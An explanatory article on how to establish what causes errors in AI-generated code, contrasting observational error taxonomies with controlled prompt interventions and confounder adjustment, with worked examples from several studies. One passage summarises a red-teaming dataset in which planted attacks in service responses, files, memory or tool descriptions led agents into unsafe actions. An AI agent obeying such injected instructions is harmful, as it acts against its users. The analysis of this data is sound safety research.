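# Testing what causes errors in AI-generated code: controlled intervention and observational error analysis

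## What it means to say that something caused a coding error

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text, much of it program code, to predict how a text continues. Many people now use such models to write software, and some of the resulting code is wrong. To find out why, researchers have mostly read through faulty programs, sorted them into named categories (an error taxonomy) and suggested a likely cause for each category. This is observational error analysis, in which the researcher changes nothing and reruns nothing. Controlled intervention adds an experiment, in which the researcher alters the suspected cause, has the model write the code again and checks whether the error goes away or occurs less often.

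In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a function that checks whether two words "have the same characters". The intended function ignores repeated letters, so it should accept "ad" and "dad", which both contain only the letters a and d. The model's code instead compares how often each letter occurs in each word, which makes it a test for anagrams. It accepts "add" and "dad" but rejects "ad" and "dad".

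It is easy to run together three different statements about this failure:

1. The code compares letter counts where it should compare sets of letters.
2. The model seems to have taken "same characters" to mean "the same characters, equally often".
3. The phrase "same characters" in the prompt made the model write an anagram test.

Anyone can check the statement about the code by running it. The statement about the misunderstanding is an inference, because the code fits that reading of the phrase but nobody observed the model reading it that way. The statement about the phrase is a stronger claim, because it implies that a different phrase would have led to different code. Studying the faulty program can't settle whether that is true. Chen and colleagues reworded the phrase and had the model try again, and the new code passed.

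### How models write code and how tests grade it

A model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the code written so far. The software running the model then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the code. These steps repeat until the program is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next, so a prompt has a probability of failure rather than a fixed result.

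Researchers use tests to determine which attempts count as failures. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Chen and colleagues used two collections of programming problems, which average seven and three tests per problem, and counted a program as a mistake if it failed any test. Larger tasks work in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each task has two kinds of tests, both hidden from the model. Some fail on the unrepaired code and should pass afterwards, and others, called regression tests, pass beforehand and should still pass afterwards.

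So "fail" means "failed the tests", which is not quite the same as "wrong". The anagram code would pass a set of tests that had no pair like "ad" and "dad". Tests can also reject correct code. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. The engineers picked these tasks because models often failed them, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 362. But a researcher who collects failures to explain will end up with the same kind of task.

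Other benchmarks have this problem too. OpenAI estimated in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Flawed benchmarks can both pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after reviewers repaired a benchmark's tests and descriptions. The verdict changed for 170 of them, with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

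### Cause as a difference under intervention

Programmers have long faced a version of this question when they debug. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller breaks a software failure into steps. A programmer creates a defect in the code, running the defective code corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption may then lead to a visible failure. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller defines a cause as something without which the failure would not have occurred. This definition would make the electricity supply a cause of every crash, so he narrows it to a minimal difference between the failing run and the closest run that succeeds.

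Zeller accepts that reading the code, watching it run and comparing good runs with bad ones can all suggest possible causes, but he holds that only an experiment can confirm one, by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the failure disappears. "The proof of the error is in the fix," he writes. His textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* turns this into a routine of observing a failure, forming a hypothesis about its cause, testing a prediction from it, and then refining or replacing the hypothesis.

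The routine carries over to language models, with some changes. Zeller asks how an existing defect leads to a failure, whereas the question here is why the model wrote the defect. He also holds that nobody can prove causality unless runs repeat exactly. Sampled code varies between runs, so a cause has to be something that changes how often the model fails.

One of his distinctions, between a cause and an error, still holds in full. The code of an e-mail virus causes an infection, but its presence in the e-mail is not an error. Similarly, the phrase "same characters" is ordinary English, and it could have caused the anagram code even if nobody wrote a bad prompt.

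The more general theory is the interventionist account of causation, which owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Its core idea is that X causes Y if changing X, in the right way, changes Y. Pearl's notation for "changing X in the right way" is do(X = x). In a model of the system, as Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, the operation deletes whatever normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves everything else alone. For a factor X that is either present or absent, such as an ambiguous phrase, the effect on failure is then

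effect of X = P(fail | do(X present)) − P(fail | do(X absent)).

The first term is the probability of failure when the researcher puts the phrase in, and the second is the probability when the researcher takes it out. An effect of 0.10 means ten more failures per hundred attempts.

Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, measured differences of this form for whole parts of a prompt. GPT-4 Turbo passed 81.7% of 164 short Python problems with the full prompt and 39.6% when they deleted only the plain-language instructions. Including the instructions therefore has an effect on failure of about −0.42.

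Woodward's conditions for an intervention, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, define "in the right way" and apply readily to prompt editing. The researcher's edit alone must determine whether the phrase is there. The edit must affect the outcome only through that phrase. A rewording that also hints at the solution breaks this condition, as does a pill when patients recover because they took a pill and not because of the drug in it. The choice of which tasks to edit must not depend on anything that itself influences failure, so a researcher who rewords only the easy tasks learns little. The other causes of failure must stay the same, including the model, settings and tests.

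According to the encyclopedia, however, when causes interact, the size of one cause's effect depends on the values of the others. A number like −0.42 therefore applies only to the model and set of problems it was measured on.

### Why the observed difference can mislead

Observational error analysis measures a quantity without do(), P(fail | X present) − P(fail | X absent), which is the difference in failure rates between prompts that happened to contain the phrase and prompts that did not. This can differ greatly from the difference under do(). For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one. Air pressure is a confounder because it influences both the suspected factor and the outcome, and so makes them occur together. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational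 Settings* (2018) describes confounding as this discrepancy between the observed probability and the one under do().

In coding tasks, difficulty is an obvious candidate for a common cause, because a complicated task is harder both to describe without ambiguity and to solve. In an invented example, a researcher has 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, with one attempt at each.

| Task | Ambiguous phrase | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
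|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | present | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Hard | absent | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Easy | present | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Easy | absent | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Of the 100 prompts with the phrase, 60 led to failures, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. The observed difference, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, overstates the phrase's effect. The phrase raises the failure rate by only ten percentage points within the hard tasks, and by the same amount within the easy tasks. Most of the difference arises because the phrase appears mainly in hard tasks, where failures are more common.

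To get the effect under intervention, weight each failure rate by how common hard and easy tasks are overall, and not by how common they are among prompts with the phrase. With z standing for difficulty, the formula is

P(fail | do(X)) = Σ P(fail | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z.

This gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45 when every prompt contains the phrase, and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35 when none does. The effect is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, a quarter of the observed difference.

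Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives this adjustment formula and says plainly that it is correct only if z is the one thing that influences both the phrase and the failures, an assumption that the data in the table cannot confirm or refute. Someone who never recorded difficulty could not use the formula. More data would not help, because the observed difference would still be 0.40 with 200,000 tasks in the same proportions. An experiment avoids these problems. If the researcher runs all 200 prompts with the phrase and then all 200 without it, the expected counts are 90 failures with the phrase and 70 without, and the researcher needs no theory of what makes a task hard.

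A factor with no effect on failure can still predict failure perfectly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the smallest such case, in which X and Y are both exact copies of a hidden common cause. Suppose 30% of tasks have some hidden trait, exactly those tasks contain the phrase, and exactly those tasks fail. Every prompt with the phrase then fails and every other prompt passes, but inserting the phrase everywhere or deleting it everywhere leaves the failure rate at 30%. Confounding can also hide a real effect, for instance if authors take most care over wording when a task is hard.

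### One failure, or failures in general

A claim about what caused a coding error can concern a single failure or failures in general. "The phrase 'same characters' caused this anagram code to fail" is about a single failure, while "Ambiguous phrases raise the failure rate by ten points" is a general claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains that philosophers call the first kind token causation, as in "The drought caused the famine", and the second type causation, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes".

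Neither claim follows simply from the other. In the invented table, 60 of the 100 tasks with the ambiguous phrase failed, and a researcher reading those failures would find the phrase in every one. Without the phrase, we would expect 50 of the same tasks to fail, 48 hard and 2 easy. If the phrase never prevents a failure, it caused ten of the 60. The general claim that the phrase causes failures is therefore true, but the claim that it caused a particular failure is false for most of these 60 failures.

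Pearl puts the two kinds of question on different levels. How removing the phrase would change the failure rate is a question about intervention. Whether this particular failure would have happened without the phrase is a counterfactual question, because it asks how an attempt that already took place would have gone under a different condition. He points out that controlled experiments alone do not answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and see how the same patient would have fared without it. A language model is easier to retest because its stored parameters are the same after the first attempt as before, so a researcher can give it the identical task with and without the phrase. But unless the researcher also controls the random draw of tokens, the second attempt will use a new draw and may pass by chance.

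The simple test can also give the wrong answer about a single failure when a second possible cause would have produced the same result. In the encyclopedia's example, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental morphine overdose, but her disease would have killed her without it. Similarly, an ambiguous phrase in a prompt might mislead a model when a badly chosen function name would otherwise have misled it in the same way. Deleting the phrase would change nothing, even though the phrase misled the model in the original failure. Researchers can avoid this mistake by disabling the backup cause first and then varying the suspected one, as geneticists do with genes that can substitute for each other.

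### Where a cause may lie

The examples so far have put the cause in the wording of the prompt, because wording is easy to see and to edit. It is one of several places to look:

- the prompt, including its examples, its function names and the order of its instructions;
- the surrounding code, where the model may copy an existing bug or follow an outdated comment;
- the earlier steps of a run, when the model works as a coding agent that reads files, edits code and runs tests in sequence, and a wrong turn at one step shapes the steps after it;
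- the model's internals, meaning the numbers (activations) that it computes while it processes the text;
- the training data, which Chen and colleagues suspect when a model writes Python that calls `split` as though it accepted a search pattern, as the Java function of that name does;
- the tests, if they reject code that does what the task asked.

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A phrase can mislead a model only because training disposed the model to continue it in a certain way, and that disposition acts through the activations. The prompt, the training data and the internals may all have caused the same anagram code, in that changing any of them would have prevented it. Someone who calls one of them "the" cause is indicating which change they have in mind. Faulty tests are the exception, because if the tests reject correct code, the model made no coding error to explain.

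## What observational error analysis shows and where it misleads

Researchers usually begin by reading failures to learn which of these places to look in. They use open coding, a method from the social sciences in which "coding" means labelling. They start without a fixed list of categories, write down what they see in each case and build the list from their notes.

### From failed programs to a taxonomy

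In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the method to six models released in 2022 and 2023. They gave each model the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, set the temperature to zero so that others could repeat the results, and ran the benchmark's tests on the resulting programs. They also read the programs that passed and found 19 that were still wrong. In all, they collected 557 incorrect programs, ranging from 144 by the small model InCoder to 18 by GPT-4.

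Two of the researchers randomly sampled 160 of these programs. For each one, they ran the failing tests, stepped through the code until they found the faulty part, and noted what was wrong with it. They judged each program by its own approach, because a program can differ from the benchmark's reference solution and still be on the way to a correct result. They used their notes to draw up a first list of labels, seven for the kind of mistake and eight for its location in the code.

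Four people then labelled ten more programs independently and agreed poorly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.37 for the kind of mistake and 0.32 for its location. The first list lacked labels for some of the mistakes. The four discussed their disagreements, added labels and labelled ten new programs, and kappa rose to 0.68 for kind and 0.69 for location. After one more revision, a third batch of ten required no new labels, and the final lists had 13 kinds of mistake and 14 locations. Two of the four labelled the remaining programs, reached a kappa of 0.91 on both lists and resolved the last few dozen disagreements by discussion. The labelling took 328 person-hours, or about 35 minutes per program.

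The final step is to count the labels. The most common mistakes were code that took an entirely wrong direction and code with an incorrect condition. More than 40% of the location labels were for whole blocks that were missing or wrong, so most of these programs needed more than a one-line repair. Meaningless code made up 7% to 25% of the four weaker models' failures, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none. The proportions are now out of date, but researchers still use the procedure.

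Readers can agree closely on how to label the error in a program even when the label doesn't identify what caused it. In one of the 557 programs, the model StarCoder repeats the anagram mistake by comparing the sorted letters of two words instead of their sets of letters. Wang and colleagues correctly list this as a method call error, which anyone can check by reading the code, but the label doesn't connect the error to the phrase "same characters" or to anything else in the prompt.

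They nevertheless call their kinds of mistake "root causes". *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does the same, sorting 12,837 errors from 14 models into 19 "root causes". One is a missing import, meaning that the program lacks the line that makes a library available to it. The paper's repair tool adds this line by a fixed rule after the model has written the code. If the program then runs, the missing import caused the crash, in Zeller's sense. But the repair works whatever made the model leave the line out, so it doesn't show why the model made the mistake.

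Wang and colleagues offer weaker evidence when they suggest why a model made or avoided a mistake. In one passage they suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote no meaningless code because they are much larger than the other four models, and in another that the two may have avoided it because they trained on much more data. Both explanations are plausible, but counting errors across these six models can't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because the same two models have more of both.

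The labels do help GPT-4 repair programs. It fixed 19 of 102 incorrect programs when the prompt included the human labels for what was wrong, and 7 without them. This experiment tested repair rather than what caused the errors, and part of the gain must come from a person having already found the fault.

### Labelling 86,726 failures

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice*, used a language model to do most of the work of labelling 86,726 failed programs. Labelling them all by hand, at 35 minutes each, would take about 51,000 hours. Seven models had written the programs while attempting 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. Of the failures, 52,669 did not compile, meaning that they could not be translated from source code into a runnable program, and 34,057 crashed or raised an error while running.

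They adapted their categories from an earlier taxonomy, and two experts labelled 600 programs by hand, 75 per language for each of the two types of failure. A program can have several compilation errors, so for these they measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both experts chose divided by the number that either chose, and got about 0.8. For runtime errors, where each program gets one label, Cohen's kappa (a two-person relative of Fleiss' measure) was about 0.62. The experts then resolved their differences through discussion. GPT-4.1-mini matched the final labels exactly for 84% to 91% of the compilation failures, depending on the language, and for 81% to 91% of the runtime failures.

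An accuracy of 81% is respectable, but with 75 programs per language it has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The mistakes were also skewed towards one label. When a program crashed with a bare memory fault, GPT-4.1-mini tended to choose "out of bounds", which means reading past the end of a list or array, even if the true cause was endless recursion or exhausted memory. Nogueira and colleagues corrected the counts for the error rates they had measured and found the same overall trends. GPT-4.1-mini is also one of the seven models whose programs it labelled. The researchers report its accuracy only by language, so it is unclear whether its labels are less reliable for its own code.

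Their main counts, for ordinary prompts, are as follows. Each percentage is a share of the labels in that language.

| | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation error labels | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |
| Missing import | 56.6% | 8.1% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Runtime error labels | 1,616 | 4,051 | 2,955 | 5,700 |
| Out of bounds | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
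| Numeric overflow | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |

Much of the apparent Rust-specific weakness in the last row comes from how each language handles overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. In the mode used here, a Rust program stops with an error, whereas programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong number. The same mistake is therefore counted in the table if the model writes Rust but can be missed if it writes Java. The anagram function would have been excluded from this corpus for a similar reason. It compiles, runs and returns a wrong answer, and Nogueira and colleagues left out wrong answers because labelling them requires a judgement about what the program should have done.

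Comparing models by the share of each error type can also mislead, because a model can have a higher share of an error but a lower count. In C++, Gemini 2.0 Flash left out an import 532 times and Qwen2.5 14B did so 1,331 times. Yet missing imports make up 93.2% of Gemini's compilation labels and only 53.5% of Qwen's, because Gemini made so few other mistakes.

With those cautions, observational error analysis establishes how common each visible error is for given models, tasks and languages. A few categories account for most of the failures, which helps people decide what to check for automatically. The counts also show which hypotheses are worth testing. Type errors in Rust are a good candidate, because the models made 5,616 of them, compared with fewer than 1,600 type errors in any other language. Nogueira and colleagues suggest two reasons, Rust's strict type system and the smaller amount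 of Rust in the training data, and the counts fit either one.

They changed one thing themselves, by prompting the models to reason step by step before answering. The share of missing imports in C++ fell from 56.6% to 40.7%, and the total number of labels also fell, so there were roughly 1,400 fewer missing imports. Because the problems and models stayed the same, this is evidence that the prompt caused the drop, whereas everything in the table is observational.

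### When the benchmark decides the count

A failure taxonomy includes no successes, so counting how often a factor appears in it gives only P(factor | fail). A causal claim requires comparing P(fail | factor) with P(fail | no factor), because a factor present in most failures may also be present in most successes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an existing taxonomy of multi-agent system failures whose creators noted that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

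Pakhomov and Nijkamp also worked through an example of their own, using data about safety rather than coding. The data come from ActBench, which contains 24,000 recorded agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless task and a version with a planted attack meant to make the agent do something unsafe. They asked which channel the successful attacks came through. Of the 9,199 unsafe outcomes in the tasks they could label, 84.9% came through service responses (data that an outside service returned to the agent). The rest came through local files, the agent's stored memory or the descriptions of its tools.

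Attacks through service responses succeeded about as often as attacks through the local channels, in 7,810 of 13,500 runs (57.9%) compared with 1,389 of 2,460 (56.5%). Most successful attacks came through service responses mainly because the attack was placed there in 225 of the 266 labelled task pairs (84.6%). Their large share of the successes therefore doesn't show that agents trust outside services too much.

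The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have equal odds. After adjusting for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp obtained an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are compatible with service responses cutting the odds of an unsafe action by more than a third or doubling them.

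So the channel may still matter, but this corpus is not enough to tell. Only one method of attack used both channels, with 195 task pairs in one and 12 in the other, so the adjustment had little data to compare. The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to the attacks, since agents failed 13.5% of the attack-free twins in the service group and 8.8% of those in the local group. The researchers could find the point where the agent first met the attack in 96.7% of the service runs but only 69.3% of the local ones. Because the local figure fell just under the 70% minimum they had set before looking at any outcome, they declared the measurement unusable. They conclude more generally that a claim about what in a run's history caused a failure needs to be tested by actually rerunning the task with that part of the history changed.

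### Why long runs seem to fail

Comparing failures with successes avoids the base-rate mistake, but the comparison can still mislead if the two groups come from different tasks. An often-repeated observation is that coding agents' failed runs are longer than their successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked this in *Beyond Resolution Rates* using 9,374 trajectories, which are recorded sequences of an agent's actions and their results. The trajectories came from 19 agents, almost all of which had attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once.

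In the first analysis, which compared each agent's failures with its own successes across all tasks, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Task difficulty could explain the whole pattern, because agents fail mostly on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent fails. Every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved.

They then compared, within each task, the agents that had solved it with those that had not. This was possible only for the 416 tasks that some agents had solved and others had not. No agent had solved another 55 tasks, including 12 that needed only small repairs, and every agent had solved the remaining 29. Within the 416 tasks, the direction reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, or 63%. Chance would very rarely produce such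 a lopsided result (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

Comparing runs on the same task rules out task difficulty as an explanation, but the runs then come from different agents, so differences between the agents could explain the result. A hypothetical example with two agents and three tasks shows how both comparisons could have produced their results.

| Task | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 steps, solved | 30 steps, solved |
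| Medium | 30 steps, failed | 40 steps, solved |
| Hard | 40 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Each agent's failures were longer on average than its successes. The weaker agent's failures averaged 35 steps and its one success took 20, while the stronger agent's one failure took 50 steps and its successes averaged 35. But on the medium task, the only one with mixed results, the successful run was longer. The number of steps had no effect on the result in any of these runs, because the task and the agent together determined both.

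So a developer can't learn from either comparison whether letting an agent run longer would help. Holding both the agent and the task fixed would require several runs of each agent on each task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one. Even repeated runs would not be enough, since a run can be long because it has already gone wrong. A direct test would change the step limit and measure whether the success rate changes.

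The same doubt applies to the behaviour Mehtiyev and Assunção recommend in place of length. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Mehtiyev and Assunção propose watching for early edits as a sign that a run is likely to fail, and a correlation is enough for that purpose. But better models may both read more before editing and write better repairs. Their own data support this explanation. Changing the model inside one agent framework, SWE-agent, changed the share of solved tasks by up to 51.5 percentage points, whereas changing the framework around Claude 4 Sonnet changed it by 3.8. It is still unclear whether a weak model would do better if its instructions made it wait before editing.

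### Correcting for confounders in existing data

Someone who can't rerun anything can best address these problems by recording the confounders and correcting for them, as the adjustment formula did for difficulty in the invented table of hard and easy tasks. Two groups have tried this on code generation with many more variables.

In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025) studied code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to read or maintain, such as badly formed variable names. They scored how readily a model produces a smelly piece of code by taking the median of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in that piece, each given everything before it. They then estimated how this score depends on the rule for choosing tokens, the model's size, its architecture and the wording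 of the prompt. They adjusted each estimate for features of the code, including its number of lines, number of tokens and the size of its syntax tree (the nested structure that a parser finds in it). They concluded that prompt wording and architecture matter most.

This works only if the features are confounders, and the evidence that Velasco and colleagues cite for including them suggests that some are not. According to the studies they cite, sampling at a high temperature gives longer and more deeply nested code, larger models write more concisely, and detailed prompts draw out longer answers. Length would then be a result of what Velasco and colleagues varied. If one way of choosing tokens makes programs longer, and longer programs contain more smells, comparing only programs of equal length would hide that effect. Adjusting for difficulty was right in the earlier table because difficulty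 came before the ambiguous phrase, whereas length comes after the choice of how to pick tokens.

This problem affects the experiment on choosing tokens, where the model completed half-finished programs. The adjustment was also unnecessary there, since the researchers chose the rule and the finished code could not have influenced their choice. In the other three experiments, they scored existing code from GitHub under each model or prompt. The code's features are then the same in every condition, so adjusting for them does little harm. But the score measures the probability a model assigns to a smell already in the code, and a model might assign it a fairly high probability and still seldom write one.

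Velasco and colleagues checked their estimates in four ways: they added a random variable, replaced the real treatment with a random one, simulated an unrecorded confounder, and repeated the analysis on parts of the data. These are good ways to catch a fragile estimate, but they would not catch the mistake about length, because an estimate that leaves out part of the effect can still be stable.

In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) come closer to examining what in a prompt leads to faulty code. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase programming problems using 12 different instructions, such as making the text shorter or more formal, and had three models write code from the rephrased problems. They measured 255 linguistic features of each prompt and ten properties of the code, including the share of tests it passed. They then used an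 algorithm to search the data for a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second.

The study used double machine learning to estimate the size of the effects. One model predicts the suspected cause from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from them. A third model then relates the unpredicted variation in the cause to the unpredicted variation in the outcome, so the estimate excludes variation that the confounders can explain.

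The rephrasing instructions are an intervention, since the researchers decided which to apply. The step from features of the wording to the quality of the code is observational, because nobody changed one feature while holding the other 254 fixed. For that step, Ji and colleagues rely on the global Markov assumption, which says that if the graph shows two variables as separated once certain others are fixed, the two are statistically independent under that condition. They also assume that the 255 features capture everything in a prompt that affects the code. A rephrasing that gave away part of the solution or slightly changed the task could violate this assumption without the features capturing the change. They also discarded features that showed no correlation, which is safe only if no confounder cancelled out a real effect.

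The true causal graph is unknown, so the researchers checked theirs by how well it predicted the results. It accounted for about 80% of the variation in most of the code measures. This is weak evidence that the graph is correct, as an example similar to those they use to warn against relying on correlation shows. Suppose Z is a property of the task, such as its difficulty, X is the quality of the prompt and Y is the quality of the code, with X = 2Z and Y = 10X + Z. Then Y = 21Z predicts the code's quality perfectly without including X, even though raising X by one while holding Z fixed would raise Y by ten.

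Ji and colleagues found that for GPT-Neo, the smallest of the three models, the variety of determiners (words like "the" and "this") was the feature most often identified as mainly responsible for a change in the code. They take this as a sign that GPT-Neo had learned its training problems too closely. But determiners may also vary along with some property of the prompts that nobody recorded. Rewriting the prompts so that only their determiners change, and generating the code again, would help distinguish the two explanations.

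## Stating a causal claim so that it can be tested

The idea about determiners is easy to test because it concerns words that a researcher can change. Most labels in an error taxonomy don't, such as "the model misread the requirement", which describes an event inside the model that a researcher can't change directly by editing the prompt. To test that label, a researcher has to restate it as a claim about something they can change and predict how the change will affect the code.

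To state a causal claim so that it can be tested, a researcher has to choose the factor, the contrast, what to hold fixed, and the outcome. For the anagram program that Chen and colleagues found, the factor is the phrase "have the same characters".

The contrast is whatever replaces the phrase, and it determines what the experiment tests. Deleting the phrase doesn't work here because it leaves no task. Replacing the phrase with "use the same set of letters, however often each occurs" removes the ambiguity, but it also states the fact that the model got wrong. Replacing it with "are made of the same characters" adds no information, so it tests whether the exact wording matters. If the explicit version fixes the error and the paraphrase doesn't, "the prompt left out a requirement" describes the error better than "the model misread it".

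The rest of the prompt should stay fixed, along with the model, settings and tests, but it can hide the effect of the ambiguous phrase. If the prompt includes an example with "ad" and "dad", the model can infer the intended meaning however the sentence is worded. A function name that repeats the phrase can still cause the error after the sentence is reworded. The result therefore applies to the phrase when it appears with that function name and those examples.

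The researcher should record two outcomes for each program, whether it makes the predicted error, here rejecting "ad" and "dad", and whether it fails any test. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs fail before the edit, 30 of them because they compare letter counts. If 40 still fail afterwards but only two compare letter counts, the phrase caused the anagram error and the new wording introduced another problem. Someone who recorded only test failures would conclude that the phrase had no effect. If failures drop to 30 and all 30 programs compare letter counts, the edit reduced other errors, and the claim about misreading has failed its test.

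### Checking what an edit changed

The experiment also works only if the edit changes the factor and nothing else that matters. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) is an early use of such experiments on code. It takes three conditions from earlier work on testing models: the edited program must still be able to solve the task, it must look like code that people write, and the edit must change only the property under study. The study gave ten models the first part of a correct program to complete, then altered that part without changing its behaviour, for instance by reversing an if-else statement, swapping two independent lines or renaming variables. Some of these edits led to incorrect completions on more than 20% of tasks.

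Hooda and colleagues point out that no edit can meet the last condition exactly. If a program has properties p and q, it also has the properties "p and q" and "p or q", so an edit that removes p also removes at least one other property. They therefore used edits that change as few properties as possible. Even so, their two ways of renaming variables change different things. Random five-letter names remove the hints that good names give and make the code look strange. Shuffling the existing names keeps the words familiar but makes them misleading.

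Edits to ordinary language are harder to control than edits to code, because a researcher can run two programs to see whether they behave alike but can't check two sentences that way. Rewording usually changes the prompt's length, and often changes how much information it contains and how closely it resembles the model's training data. This resemblance matters because many benchmark problems are public, and a model may have memorised the original wording along with its solution.

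*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) describes an intervention that changed several things at once. In SWT-Bench, the model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. For 11 failures, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt based on the failure's label, and seven of the tests then worked. For one failure labelled "wrong API call", meaning that the model had used a library incorrectly, the added sentence told the model to "fully understand and properly use" a named library. The improvement could come from the library's name, the urging to take care, the extra length or a lucky second attempt, so it is weak evidence that the label identified the cause.

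To check that an edit changes only the intended factor, the researcher can compare the two prompts word by word and ask someone who doesn't know the hypothesis to write down what each one requires. If the answers differ in anything but the factor, the edit has changed the task. If token probabilities are available, the average probability the model assigns to each prompt gives a rough measure of familiarity. It is better to test several rewordings of the same factor than one, because they are unlikely to share the same side effects. A placebo edit, which leaves the factor unchanged, shows how much a change of that size matters by itself.

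### The effect of each part of a prompt

CodeSCM, the framework behind the earlier figure of −0.42 for plain-language instructions, applies these choices to whole parts of a prompt. Gupta and colleagues divide a prompt into the instructions, the code syntax (such as the line that declares the function and its inputs), the words in the function's name, and input-output examples. The contrast for each part is its absence, or a standard name such as `func` in the case of the function's name. The total effect is then

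total effect = A(full prompt) − A(prompt without the part),

where A is the share of problems the model solves.

They also wanted to know whether a model uses the meaning of a part or reacts to its surface form. Their causal graph has two unobserved variables between the prompt and the result, one for the meaning of the natural language and one for the meaning of the code. An effect that passes through either variable is mediated, and an effect that bypasses both is direct. To measure the direct effect, they changed a part's form in a way that should leave its meaning alone:

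direct effect = A(full prompt) − A(prompt with the part altered but its meaning kept).

The researchers added a meaningless prefix to the instructions and to the function's name. They altered the code syntax by inserting a block that never runs. In the examples, they replaced each statement that an output equals some value with two statements, one that the output is at least that value and one that it is at most that value.

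The table gives both effects on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Each cell shows the total effect and then the direct effect, in percentage points.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | WizardCoder-15B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 42.1 / 1.2 | 30.5 / 5.5 | 33.5 / 3.7 |
| Code syntax | 1.8 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 9.8 | 0.6 / 3.7 |
| Function name | 18.9 / 1.8 | 6.1 / 2.4 | 11.0 / 3.1 |
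| Input-output examples | 5.5 / 2.4 | 12.2 / 12.2 | 6.1 / 4.3 |

The instructions matter most for all three models, and the small direct effects suggest that a meaningless prefix does little harm. Gupta and colleagues say that their estimates assume no confounders. They made the same change to every prompt, so ordinary confounding is not much of a threat. The assumption that the altered parts keep their meaning is the main weakness, because nobody observed the two variables that represent that meaning. For instance, the change to the examples isn't always harmless, because Python cannot use `>=` to compare dictionaries.

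The direct and total effects also come from different contrasts, so the direct effect is not a share of the total. Removing the code syntax lowered WizardCoder's score by 4.3 points, while keeping the syntax and adding a block that never runs, as a distraction, lowered it by 9.8.

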